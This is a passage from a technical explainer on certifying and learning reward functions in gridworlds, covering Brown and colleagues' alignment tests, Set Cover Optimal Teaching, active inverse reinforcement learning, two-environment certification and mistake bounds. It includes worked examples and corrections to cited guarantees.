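With two features, the polytope is a wedge in a plane with at most two faces, so the list never has more than two inequalities, however large the gridworld. With three or more features, the polytope can have any number of faces, like a pyramid whose base can have any number of sides. The tester can shorten the test by making it stricter. If suitable pairs of paths exist, k questions are enough to enclose a narrower region around the tester's weights that lies entirely inside the polytope. No misaligned agent can pass this shorter test either, but more aligned agents fail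 it.

### How many queries each type needs

Brown and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that a tester can check a rational agent with k features using one weight query, at most k reward queries, or at most k(d + 1) value queries, where d is the number of cells a move can lead to. With any of these query types, the tester obtains the agent's weights and checks them against the inequalities. In the corridors, two reward queries are enough, one about a white cell and one about a grey cell. The limit for value queries is four, because each move leads to only one cell (d = 1). If the robot could slip and end up in any of three cells, the limit would be eight. If some features always occur in fixed proportions, fewer queries are enough, because the tester can drop the redundant features. If the reward answers are noisy, the tester can ask about more states and estimate the weights by linear regression.

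None of these three counts depends on the number of states. A two-feature gridworld with a million cells needs no more reward queries than one with six. The tester has to do more computation to prepare the inequalities for the larger gridworld, but only once.

The theorem gives no comparable formula for how many preferences between paths are needed. The tester needs enough of them that every agent satisfying the resulting inequalities is aligned. When moves are deterministic, a pair of paths can reproduce an inequality of the polytope exactly. When outcomes are random, Φ is an average over many possible paths, and a single path generally won't match it. The tester may then have to make up paths that no sensible robot would take, and questions about bad paths can fail an aligned agent. Suppose the tester asks whether five white cells are better than two white cells and one grey cell. The tester's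 own answer is yes (−5 against −6), but an agent with weights (−1, −2.5) says no (−5 against −4.5) and fails, although it would go north.

Strict preferences exclude the all-zero reward function, as Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) point out for ranked demonstrations in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. But this works only if the agent can answer that it has no preference. If it has to choose, an agent with all-zero weights can flip a coin for each question and pass the two-question test one time in four.

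### Random preferences and the logarithm

Brown and colleagues also write that logarithmically many preferences over randomly generated paths are enough to represent the polytope accurately. They rely on Brown, Goo and Niekum, who studied how quickly random preferences shrink the set of weights that a learner still considers possible. In their calculation, each preference removes half of the remaining wrong weights, so n preferences leave 1/2ⁿ of them. Removing 99 per cent would take seven preferences (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6).

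The halving assumes that the wrong weights are spread evenly over the questions that would exclude them, but weights that point in nearly the same direction as the tester's give the same answer to nearly every question. With two features and questions whose inequalities point in random directions, the chance that one question excludes a given set of weights is its angle from the tester's weights divided by 180 degrees. For weights 1.8 degrees away, this is one in 100. The first question removes half of all directions, but after n questions the average share left is 1/(n + 1), so removing 99 per cent on average takes 99 questions rather than the seven that halving would imply. Random examples approach a threshold just as slowly. With more features the share falls as a higher power of n, but for a fixed number of features it still does not fall exponentially.

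Certification requires the remaining weights to lie entirely inside the polytope, so even a correct result about volume would not be enough. In the corridors, the polytope covers 7.4 per cent of all directions, and every agent in it goes north. Suppose a series of questions leaves only the directions between (−1, −4.1) and (−1, −1.9), which are 3.9 per cent of the total. This smaller region is unsafe because it crosses a face of the polytope and includes an agent with weights (−1, −1.95), which goes east. Brown and Niekum raise the same objection to Cakmak and Lopes's earlier method for choosing demonstrations, which stops when the volume of possible weights falls below a threshold. The threshold does not indicate the loss unless someone tunes it for each environment.

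To certify an agent in the corridors, random questions must produce a cut between the tester's weights and each of the two faces, which lie 12.5 and 14.0 degrees away. Seven random questions do this about 16 per cent of the time, and it takes 49 to reach 95 per cent. After 49 questions, the remaining region averages 7.2 degrees, compared with 26.6 for the polytope, so the test fails roughly three quarters of the directions it should pass. The two questions the tester derives from the faces certify the agent every time and fail none of those directions.

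### The island

Brown and colleagues demonstrate their method in a gridworld based on a set of AI safety test environments. A robot on an island has to reach a green goal (weight 50) across white cells (−1) without stepping into the blue water (−50). Removing the redundant inequalities leaves two preference questions. To pass, the robot must prefer moving to the goal over visiting more white cells, and prefer white cells to blue ones. These two answers certify any rational robot that shares the three features.

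Asking for the rewards of the three colours directly would take three queries, and working them out from values could take six. Two inequalities cannot determine the three weights, but certification doesn't require the exact weights. A robot whose penalty for water is a thousand times the tester's will behave just as well on this island. Asking instead which way the robot would step from selected cells does not prove that it will behave well there.

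A second world replaces the water with red lava, and again two questions are enough. On the better path in one question, the robot starts in the lava, bumps into the edge of the grid, steps out to the left and takes an indirect route to the goal. The worse path is more direct but crosses more lava. A well-behaved robot would hardly ever be in the lava, but exact alignment has to hold there too.

The certificate is valid only for the environment from which the tester derived the inequalities. The agent with weights (−1, −3) passed in the corridors, but in another gridworld, where it must choose between seven white cells and two grey ones, it takes the grey route for −6 instead of the white route for −7. The tester prefers the white route at −7 to the grey one at −8. If the tester knows in advance which environments the agent will face, Brown and colleagues suggest requiring the weights to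 lie in the polytopes of all of them. The second gridworld adds the inequality 7w₁ − 2w₂ > 0, which the agent with weights (−1, −3) fails. This inequality is stricter than 2w₁ − w₂ > 0 for any agent that dislikes white cells, so it makes the old comparison of north and east redundant, and two questions still certify an agent for both gridworlds.

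## Choosing demonstrations that pin down a reward function

A preference question tests one inequality, but a single demonstration can establish several. If an optimal agent goes north in the four-corridor gridworld, an observer can conclude that north is at least as good as each of east, south and west, which gives three inequalities. The smallest number of demonstrations that establishes every inequality in an environment is, in effect, the teaching dimension of the reward function in that environment.

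Brown and Niekum treat choosing demonstrations as a machine teaching problem. The learner infers reward weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The teacher wants the smallest set of demonstrations from which the learner will infer weights whose optimal policy loses at most ε in expected return under the teacher's reward. This loss is averaged over starting states, so the condition is weaker than alignment in every state. The size of the set can be measured in whole paths or in state-action pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the teacher takes there.

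Where a demonstration starts can matter more than how long it is. In Brown and Niekum's six-cell gridworld, a grey cell lies between the top right corner and the exit. Suppose the teacher starts in the bottom right corner and walks along the bottom row to the exit. These three moves show that white cells are not rewarding and that grey cells are no better than white ones. A learner with weights (−1, −1) for white and grey cells fits this demonstration, but from the top right corner it would go straight through the grey cell, which loses 1.3 under a teacher's weights of (−1, −4). A single move down from the top right corner is more informative, because the teacher's preference for it over going left or bumping into the wall gives both of the inequalities that matter in this gridworld. One state-action pair is therefore enough.

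### Shrinking the volume of possible rewards

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, measured a demonstration by how much of the space of possible weights it rules out. Their program draws random weights from a cube and counts how many satisfy all the inequalities established so far. It then adds the demonstration that would reduce this count most, and repeats until the share of weights left falls below a threshold.

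They tried this on four navigation tasks with three features. In one task, crossing dark terrain used ten times as much battery as crossing light terrain. The program chose a single demonstration, starting where the long light route was only just better than the short dark one. With random starting points, a learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do similarly well in the two terrain tasks, and about eight times as many in the two tasks with a choice of targets.

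People seldom find such demonstrations unaided. Cakmak and Lopes asked 40 online participants for informative paths, and five gave an optimal set. Another 40 received a hint to start where the alternatives are also good, and 17 gave an optimal set. In the task where dark terrain was penalised, the unaided teachers' demonstrations failed to rule out 54 per cent of the possible weights on average, compared with 0.06 per cent for the program's.

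Cakmak and Lopes also prove a guarantee for their greedy method, but the formula needs a correction. They define G as minus the share of weights that remain, and state that G for the greedy set is at least (1 − 1/e) times G for the best set. Because G is negative, this would mean that the greedy set leaves less volume than the best one. The theorem they rely on instead supports the claim that, for the same number of demonstrations, the greedy set removes at least 63 per cent as much volume as the best set. This guarantee is weak, because the greedy set might leave 37 per cent of the volume even if the best set removed nearly all of it.

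Volume can also fall to zero before the learner knows enough. Brown and Niekum attribute this to ties. Suppose the teacher's weights are −1 for white, −2 for grey and −5 for red, and at one junction the teacher can cross either two white cells or one grey cell, both worth −2. Demonstrating both routes establishes 2w₁ ≥ w₂ and w₂ ≥ 2w₁, so w₂ = 2w₁. The weights that satisfy this equation form a plane in three-dimensional space, which has no volume, so the program stops. But the learner has been shown nothing about red cells. A learner with weights (−1, −2, −1) fits both demonstrations, yet at another junction it would cross one red cell instead of three white ones, losing 2 under the teacher's weights.

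The greedy method picks demonstrations with such ties because they reduce the volume most. The problem arises only when the tied routes have different feature totals, because equal totals give the inequality 0 ≥ 0, which excludes nothing.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum's alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), counts inequalities instead of measuring volume. It has five steps:

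1. Find an optimal policy for the teacher's weights and calculate the feature totals Φ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. Write down the inequalities that make this policy optimal.
3. Delete the redundant ones by linear programming.
4. Follow the policy from each possible starting state to generate candidate demonstrations, and record which of the remaining inequalities each candidate establishes.
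5. Add the candidate that establishes the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

The program solves for an optimal policy only once. It then finds the feature totals by solving a system of linear equations, because the totals from a state are its own features plus γ times the expected totals from the next state. Ties are not a problem because they only add inequalities to the list. Brown and Niekum prove that the procedure always ends, provided the candidates visit every state whose inequalities are on the list.

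They compared the two methods on 20 random 9-by-9 gridworlds with eight features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. They ran the volume method until no further demonstration reduced its estimate, rather than setting a volume threshold. A learner then inferred weights from each method's demonstrations. The table also includes SCOT without step 3 and a random selection of the teacher's actions.

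| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | States with a wrong action | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| SCOT, redundant inequalities kept | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random actions of the teacher | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.0 |

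The volume method stopped too early. With eight features, the region of possible weights soon becomes so small that no sampled point falls inside it, and after that no demonstration can lower the estimated volume. Each tenfold increase in the number of samples added fewer than two pairs to the set. In a separate test, the teacher always chose the same one of any tied actions, and the method still chose too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features, so ties were not the only cause.

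Much of SCOT's advantage in this comparison comes from using twice as many demonstrations. Using about as many randomly chosen pairs as SCOT reduced the loss to 0.015. Choosing the pairs well reduced it by another factor of 15, and cut the share of states with a wrong action from 10.1 to 0.7 per cent. The learner still gets about one state wrong in every two gridworlds, probably because it estimates the weights by random sampling.

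Even a learner that made no such errors might not be aligned, because demonstrations do not exclude weights on the faces of the region. Brown and colleagues later turned SCOT's demonstrations into test questions about which action an agent would take, and this test has the same gap.

### How close greedy choice comes to the smallest set

Brown and Niekum state in their main theorem that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the teaching problem, and their appendix applies this factor to the minimum number of demonstrations. But the factor applies to the problem of covering as many inequalities as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. Chekuri (2018) shows in *CS 583*, lecture notes for a course on approximation algorithms, that the greedy method then covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as many inequalities as the best choice of that many demonstrations. He also shows that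 if the method has to cover all n inequalities, it may need up to ln n + 1 times as many demonstrations as the smallest set that covers them.

Both guarantees follow from the same argument. Suppose k demonstrations can cover all the inequalities. At each step, at least one of those k must cover at least 1/k of the inequalities that remain, and the greedy choice covers at least as many. After k choices, at most 1/e of the inequalities remain, which gives the 63 per cent guarantee. Covering the rest may take several more rounds of k choices, each reducing the remainder by the same factor, and the number of rounds grows with ln n.

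The theorem cannot be read as a limit on the number of demonstrations, as an example shows. Suppose there are 30 kinds of object, each with a weight of −1, and the teacher leaves all of them alone. Demonstrating this in a room shows that nothing there has a positive weight. Two rooms hold 15 kinds each and together contain all 30, so two demonstrations are enough. Four other rooms hold 16, 8, 4 and 2 kinds, with no overlap between them, and each takes half its kinds from each 15-kind room. The greedy method starts with the room of 16. Each 15-kind room then has only seven uncovered kinds left, so the method chooses the room of eight next, and it continues until it has used all four of the other rooms. If the number of demonstrations were within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the minimum, the method would use at most three. Chekuri uses this pattern to show that the gap grows. With 2,046 inequalities,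 the greedy method uses ten demonstrations when two are enough.

Brown and Niekum cite a 1982 paper by Wolsey for their factor. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) states that Wolsey proved a logarithmic ratio for covering problems of this kind, and that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better for set cover in general unless P = NP.

The corrected guarantee is still useful for small demonstrations. Chekuri also shows that if each demonstration covers at most d inequalities, the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times as large as the smallest one. A state-action pair in a gridworld with four actions covers at most three inequalities, so the factor is 11/6. If the 9-by-9 gridworlds had four actions, SCOT's average of 17.2 pairs means the smallest sets averaged at least 9.4. In that case, the best volume-based run, which averaged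 8.5 pairs, cannot have covered every inequality in every gridworld.

### A benchmark for active learners

Brown and Niekum also used SCOT to see how close active learners, who do not know the teacher's reward function, come to a well-informed teacher. On 100 random 10-by-10 gridworlds with ten features, each query named a starting state and the teacher replied with an optimal path of 20 steps. They compared SCOT and random queries with three strategies:

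- asking where the teacher's action is most uncertain, as measured by entropy;
- asking for the path expected to change the learner's beliefs most;
- asking where the learner's current policy has the highest value at risk, here the 95th percentile of its possible loss.

All three strategies performed similarly for the first few queries. After more queries, the entropy strategy was no better than random, while the other two continued to do better. The value-at-risk strategy came close to SCOT.

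The size of the smallest teaching set is a lower bound on the number of queries an active learner needs. Brown and Niekum describe SCOT as providing such a bound, but SCOT's set can be larger than the smallest one. With four actions, a path of 20 steps can cover up to 60 inequalities, so SCOT's set is guaranteed only to be within a factor of 4.7 of the smallest. An active learner could in principle need fewer queries than SCOT. The benchmark shows that value-at-risk queries rival a good teacher's choices, but not that either is close to the best possible.

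Entropy is a poor guide because a teacher's action can be unpredictable simply when several actions are equally good, as *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) explains. In its example gridworld, the agent cannot leave a "jail" state, so every action there has the same value. An earlier method based on action entropy keeps selecting the jail for demonstrations forever and learns nothing. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms this weakness in a 6-by-6 gridworld, where another entropy strategy began better than random and then levelled off. Value at risk can also mislead, by attributing a large loss to the starting state when the doubtful decision comes much later on the path.

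Bajgar and colleagues propose asking for the demonstration expected to reveal the most about where the learner's policy goes wrong. For each state and alternative action, their method tracks whether the learner's choice is optimal, nearly optimal, or worse by at least ε(1 − γ). If every choice loses less than that, the total loss stays below ε, because the discounted sum of the per-step limits is ε(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = ε. They prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to make the policy good enough with high probability, the first such guarantee for active learning from a teacher who makes mistakes. The bound assumes the learner knows how error-prone the teacher is. With a perfect teacher, observing the teacher once in each state would be enough to determine an optimal policy.

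### Several environments and kinds of feedback

Demonstrations from one environment may reveal nothing about a feature that matters in another. Suppose a robot can choose between two one-way corridors, one with three white cells and the other with five, and each with one grey cell. The grey cells cancel out of the comparison, so no feedback about these corridors can show whether the teacher likes or dislikes grey. Larian and colleagues prove the general result by changing the reward weights in a direction that has no effect in the first environment but reverses a preference in the second. Such a direction exists if the second environment offers a difference in features that no combination of differences in the first can produce.

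Ambiguity about the reward function can vary even between environments with the same features. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of six cells in two colours and calculated which reward weights were consistent with all optimal demonstrations in each. Some layouts left a thin wedge of possible weights, and others left a much wider one.

Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), therefore chooses environments as well as feedback. Besides giving demonstrations, the teacher can compare two paths, correct a path, or stop the robot partway. HSCOT starts from a list of the inequalities that feedback in any of the training environments could establish. It greedily picks environments until together they can supply the whole list, then picks individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way. Because both stages use greedy set cover, neither is guaranteed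 to find the smallest set.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 gridworlds and 50 worlds with lava, holding back ten of each for evaluation and repeating everything ten times. HSCOT used an average of 4.3 gridworlds and 5.5 lava worlds with demonstrations, 6.3 and 7.5 with comparisons, and 5.8 and 12.0 with emergency stops. It covered all of the inequalities, while random selection with the same amount of feedback covered only a small fraction despite using slightly more environments. In gridworlds not used for teaching, HSCOT's learner had no loss with any type of feedback. In the lava worlds the average loss was close to zero, although a map of individual worlds shows a mean loss of 0.188 with emergency stops. These results are evidence that the reward function transfers to similar environments, but they do not guarantee that it transfers to an environment with a new trade-off between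 features.

Larian and colleagues also compared the types of feedback in a single gridworld, using one to 20 randomly chosen queries. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights at every budget, though comparisons came close with about 15 or more queries. The researchers write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but this happens only in their analysis of unlimited feedback.

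With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller region of possible reward functions than optimal demonstrations do, because they also rank bad paths against each other. This extra information helps a teacher whose learner will move to other environments, since a path that is bad here may be the best available elsewhere. However, it causes false fails when a tester is certifying an agent in only one environment.

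## Two designed environments that certify an agent in every environment

A tester who can decide where every action leads can use two environments to certify a rational agent, within a small loss, in all environments with the same states. The rewards don't have to be a weighted sum of known features, because the test checks each state separately.

### Finding the rewards by binary search

The test grew out of Amin and Singh's method for learning an agent's rewards from its whole policy in each of a series of designed environments. Suppose there are four rooms, and the agent's rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0 for the cellar, 0.3 for the hall, 0.8 for the kitchen and 1 for the workshop. The experimenter knows none of these numbers.

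The first stage is a knockout tournament to find the best room. The experimenter pairs up the rooms and lets the agent either stay or move to the partner room. An agent that stays in the kitchen when it could move to the hall must like the kitchen at least as much as the hall. Each experiment compares all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates, so finding the best of d rooms takes about log₂ d experiments. A second tournament finds the worst room.

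The second stage compares the other rooms with these two. In each room, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that sends it permanently to either the workshop, with probability p, or the cellar. Staying brings the room's reward at every step, and the gamble brings an average of p per step. The agent therefore stays if the room's reward is above p and gambles if it is below. In the hall, it gambles at p = 0.5, stays at 0.25, gambles at 0.375 and 0.3125, and stays at 0.28125. After these five experiments, the hall's reward must lie between 0.28125 and 0.3125. The experimenter searches for every room's reward in the same five experiments, using a separate p for each room.

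For a precision of ε, the two stages together take a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε). With 1,000 states, the two tournaments take ten experiments each, and five more narrow every reward to an interval of width 1/32, which is less than 0.05, for a total of 25. The total would fall to 15 if the tournaments shared experiments, which is possible because the first round's losers include a worst state.

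### Confirming them with two environments

Brown and colleagues recognized that a tester who already has a reference reward function can skip the search. As p rises, a rational agent switches from staying to gambling when p passes its own reward for the room. Each room thus has a threshold, and confirming a known threshold takes two questions, one on each side. The tester puts all the lower questions in one environment and all the upper ones in another. For a tester with the rewards 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the test looks like this:

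| Room | Tester's reward | Chance of workshop in first environment | Expected choice | Chance of workshop in second environment | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.3 | 0.25 | Stay | 0.35 | Gamble |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.75 | Stay | 0.85 | Gamble |

In the cellar and the workshop, every action leads back to the same room, so there is nothing to ask.

To see why passing is enough, let w, b and r be the agent's own rewards for the cellar, the workshop and the hall. The expected choices in the hall imply

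0.25b + 0.75w ≤ r ≤ 0.35b + 0.65w.

The tester can infer from the answers, rather than assume, that the agent likes no room more than the workshop and none less than the cellar. The right-hand side exceeds the left by 0.1(b − w), which cannot be negative, so b is at least w. The rewards of the hall and the kitchen each lie between two mixtures of w and b, and therefore between w and b. If b is greater than w, the tester can rescale the agent's rewards so that w becomes 0 and b becomes 1. The inequalities then put the hall between 0.25 and 0.35 and the kitchen between 0.75 and 0.85, so every reward is within 0.05 of the tester's.

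Small differences in rewards cause only small losses. If two reward functions differ by at most τ in every state, the value of any policy differs by at most τ/(1 − γ) between them. The agent's rewards may undervalue the tester's best policy by that much and overvalue the agent's own policy by the same amount, so the tester loses at most 2τ/(1 − γ). Setting τ = ε(1 − γ)/2 keeps the loss within ε. With γ = 0.9, a reward tolerance of 0.05 limits the loss to 1, where the best possible value is 10. This argument does not depend on the actions, transition probabilities or starting states, so the certificate covers environments the tester has never seen.

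An agent that passes can still make choices the tester would not. Suppose it values the hall at 0.34 and the kitchen at 0.76, while the tester values them at 0.3 and 0.8. In a new environment, the agent can stay in the hall or take a gamble with a 44 per cent chance of the kitchen and a 56 per cent chance of the cellar. It stays, because 0.44 × 0.76 = 0.334 is less than 0.34. The tester would prefer the gamble, because 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.352 is more than 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the tester loses 9 × 0.052 = 0.47, which is within the limit of 1.

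### What one query contains

Brown and colleagues contrast the constant number of queries needed for their test with the logarithmic number needed for learning. With 1,000 states and a reward tolerance of 0.05, that is two queries instead of 25. But each query returns a whole policy, which contains more choices when there are more states.

| Task, for 1,000 states | Environments | Single choices used |
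|---|---|---|
| Learn the rewards | 25 | 6,988 |
| Confirm known rewards | 2 | 1,996 |

The advantage of confirming shrinks from a factor of 12.5 to a factor of 3.5 when counted in individual choices. The difference matters if the tester has to watch the agent instead of reading its policy. An agent that gambles ends up in the best or worst state, where it has nothing left to decide, so the tester has to restart it in each of the other states.

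The number of comparisons cannot be constant either. Adding the same amount to all 1,000 rewards changes nothing, which leaves 999 independent ways the rewards can vary. With fewer than 999 comparisons, some other change to the rewards would leave every answer unchanged. An agent's rewards could then include any positive or negative multiple of that change, and the agent would still pass.

But a single choice can contain many comparisons. Suppose the agent starts in an entrance that it must leave at once. It chooses among five lotteries over the four rooms and stays for good wherever it lands. The first lottery gives each room a 25 per cent chance. Each of the others moves ten percentage points of probability into or out of the hall or the kitchen, in exchange for the cellar and workshop at one of the four odds in the test. The tester values the first lottery at 0.525 per step and each of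 the others at 0.52. An agent that picks the first satisfies all four inequalities, so this one choice can replace both environments.

For 1,000 states, one choice among 1,997 lotteries would do the same. But if the first lottery gave every state an equal chance, some alternatives would be worse by at most 0.00005 per step, and only a perfectly rational agent could choose reliably among them. Larger menus would also shorten the learner's search, so the comparison of 25 with two applies when the agent has two options in each state.

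### Indifferent agents and ties

The proof requires b to be greater than w. If they are equal, the agent is as indifferent between the rooms as one with all-zero rewards. It may pass by staying throughout the first environment and gambling throughout the second, but then walk into the cellar in a third environment and remain there. The proof does not cover this agent because the rescaling step would divide by b − w, which is zero.

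More environments of the same kind would not help. As Amin and Singh explain, an agent with constant rewards can behave like an agent with any other reward function in any number of experiments. They therefore require a learning method to be right only about agents whose rewards are not constant. This exclusion is reasonable when studying an agent that evidently has a goal, but in a safety test it leaves out an agent that might do anything.

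Adding known rewards can expose such an agent. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies people who pursue their own lasting rewards plus a task reward that the observer knows and can set. A tester could apply the same method to an agent that adds task rewards to its own. Suppose the tester attaches penalties of 0.25 to the hall, 0.75 to the kitchen and 0.95 to the workshop, and lets the agent stay in each room or leave for the cellar. An agent with the tester's rewards stays, because every room is still worth 0.05. An indifferent agent leaves to avoid the penalty. In a second task, penalties of 0.35, 0.85 and 1.05 should make an aligned agent leave all three rooms. This test depends on the size of the agent's rewards relative to the penalties, so an agent whose rewards are ten times the tester's fails, although without penalties it would behave the same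 as an agent with the tester's rewards.

When states have equal rewards, the two-environment test can fail an agent whose rewards exactly match the tester's. In the island gridworld, all the water squares share the lowest reward, and the test uses one of them as the worst state. For another water square, the lower question should offer a chance of the best state 0.05 below the square's reward of 0, but a chance cannot be negative, so Brown and colleagues set it to 0. The agent then chooses between staying in one water square and moving to another, and it fails if it moves. The tester can break the tie by adding a small chance of the goal to staying, which makes the check slightly looser. States tied for best cause the same problem in the second environment.

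### How the tolerance depends on the discount factor

The formula τ = ε(1 − γ)/2 makes the test stricter as γ approaches 1. To limit the loss to 1, the tester can allow rewards to differ by 0.05 when γ = 0.9, 0.005 when γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 when γ = 0.999. The tester's loss from the agent that stayed in the hall is 0.47 when γ = 0.9, 5.1 when γ = 0.99 and 52 when γ = 0.999, because the same disagreement counts over more steps. The theorem as stated covers environments with different discount factors, but no fixed tolerance above zero works for every γ below 1, so the tester has to know the largest discount factor before setting the odds.

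A tester can avoid this by limiting the loss per step instead of the total. Amin and colleagues measure value this way, multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ. If the rewards differ by at most 0.05, the loss is then at most 0.1 for every discount factor.

The tolerance also applies to rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the island, the tester's rewards run from −50 to 50, so a loss of 1 after rescaling is a loss of 100 on the original scale. To limit the loss to 1 on the original scale with γ = 0.9, the tester must check every rescaled reward to within 0.0005.

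The test does not measure how patient the agent is, because the choice between staying and gambling is the same for any discount factor above zero. An agent that cares less about the future than the environment's γ specifies can pass the test and then take a quick reward when the tester would want it to wait. Such an agent is not rational in the sense the theorem assumes.

An approximately aligned agent can fail the test. Suppose an agent agrees with the tester about every room except the kitchen, which it values at 0.74 instead of 0.8. In the first environment, it fails because it prefers the 75 per cent chance of the workshop to staying in the kitchen. Yet with γ = 0.9 it can never reduce the tester's discounted reward by more than 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6, because its only error is to undervalue one room. The tolerance of 0.05 allows for the worst case, in which the agent undervalues some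 states and overvalues others. In the theorem's wording, the test "determines" approximate alignment, but the proof shows only that agents that pass are approximately aligned.

### Choosing from the environments available

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for a tester to be able to send a robot from any room to any other with a probability of their choice. They also study an experimenter who has to choose from a fixed set of environments, and propose picking the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of possible rewards. In their tests, the experimenter could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even with the best single-maze method, the largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5.

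Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how quickly a learner can improve with a fixed set of environments. Their expert is more likely to choose better actions, and the learner knows how noisy the choices are. The learner first cycles through all the environments, then asks for demonstrations wherever it expects the most new information. Its loss in environments from the set falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In an environment outside the set, the learner may have a further loss that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it depends on reward differences that none of the available environments reveals.

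On sets of 100 random mazes, the method without its initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that wanders evenly around such a maze shows that all reachable squares are equally good.

When choices are noisy, two environments can be enough to learn the rewards, not just confirm them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suppose an observer knows the exact probability of every action and the level of noise. With n states and k actions, a reward function for state-action pairs has nk numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers and leaves n unknown. These unknowns correspond to the values of the states, and any choice of those values is consistent with the policy.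 A second policy, from a sufficiently different environment or under a different discount factor, can determine them up to a constant added to all the rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two environments to be different enough.

A strictly rational agent reveals only how it ranks its options, so learning its rewards still takes a search.

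### When someone else sets the tasks

A tester who cannot choose the environments may never be able to certify the agent for new ones, since every task might take place in the same maze. Amin and colleagues therefore ask how many mistakes a learner makes before it can act as a person would want. For each task, the learner proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the person's best policy by more than ε per step, averaged over starting states, the learner has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy. The tasks may come in any order, even one designed to cause mistakes.

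The learner keeps an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an oval, that contains all the reward functions still possible. It acts as if the one at the centre were correct. When it makes a mistake, the person demonstrates a policy that is better than the learner's under the true rewards but no better under the rewards at the centre. The learner can then make a flat cut through the centre and tell which side contains the true rewards. It discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

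With d unknown rewards, each cut reduces the volume at least by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume cannot shrink forever, because rewards within ε/2 of the true ones always survive. If all the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, which is of order d² log(d/ε). One of 1,000 states can serve as a reference with a reward of 0, leaving d = 999. With ε = 0.05, the limit is then about 15.7 million mistakes. If a few features determine the rewards, d is the number of features and the limit is far lower. With three features, it is 118.

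Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). Each task is a choice between nothing and one of the d unknown rewards plus a known bonus. The adversary sets the bonus so that the total is equally likely to be positive or negative, and any learner is wrong about half the time. Each answer halves the range of possible values for one reward. After a round of d such tasks, the adversary adjusts the bonuses and starts again, for about log₂(1/ε) rounds. For 999 unknown rewards and ε = 0.05, their calculation gives at least 749 mistakes on average. A learner that sets its own tasks can make all d comparisons in one environment, so it needs only a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states.

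Most of the gap between 749 and 15.7 million comes from using ellipsoids. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the centre of gravity of a region of possible weights. By Grünbaum's theorem, any flat cut through this point removes at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the region's volume. If Amin and colleagues' learner used the centre of gravity of the possible rewards, the rest of their proof would limit it to about 2.2d ln(4/ε) mistakes. This limit is about 9,500 in the example and grows with d and 1/ε in the same way as the lower bound. The ellipsoid's advantage is that its centre is easy to compute.

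Counting mistakes ignores any loss smaller than ε. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, bound the sum of all losses for a learner that sees the expert's choice after every task. If each option is a vector of d attributes, and the option vectors and the expert's weight vector have length at most 1, their method's total loss is less than 13√d, however many tasks there are. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

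The mistake bounds above assume that the person reveals their full behaviour in a task. If the person shows only single runs, starting from the state in which the learner went wrong, Amin and colleagues' bound grows roughly with d²/ε². The learner must then average many runs before it can safely make a cut.

A learner cannot tell from any of these limits when it has made its last mistake. It may make no mistakes in 1,000 tasks because they were all alike, and then fail at the next one. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner knows every reward to within ε once no possible task could cause another mistake. But a learner that cannot choose its tasks cannot deliberately reach that point.

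## An agent seen only through its actions

Queries for weights, rewards or preferences require an agent that can report on itself or a tester with access to the agent's program. Often the tester can only put the agent in a state and watch what it does. Each query then returns one action drawn from the agent's policy, though the tester can query the same state many times.

### Why no number of actions proves exact alignment

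Suppose half the actions in every state are right. An agent that acts at random answers 20 questions without a mistake with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. With 40 questions the probability falls to about one in a trillion, but no finite number of questions brings it to zero. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of sampled actions can certify that an arbitrary policy is exactly aligned.

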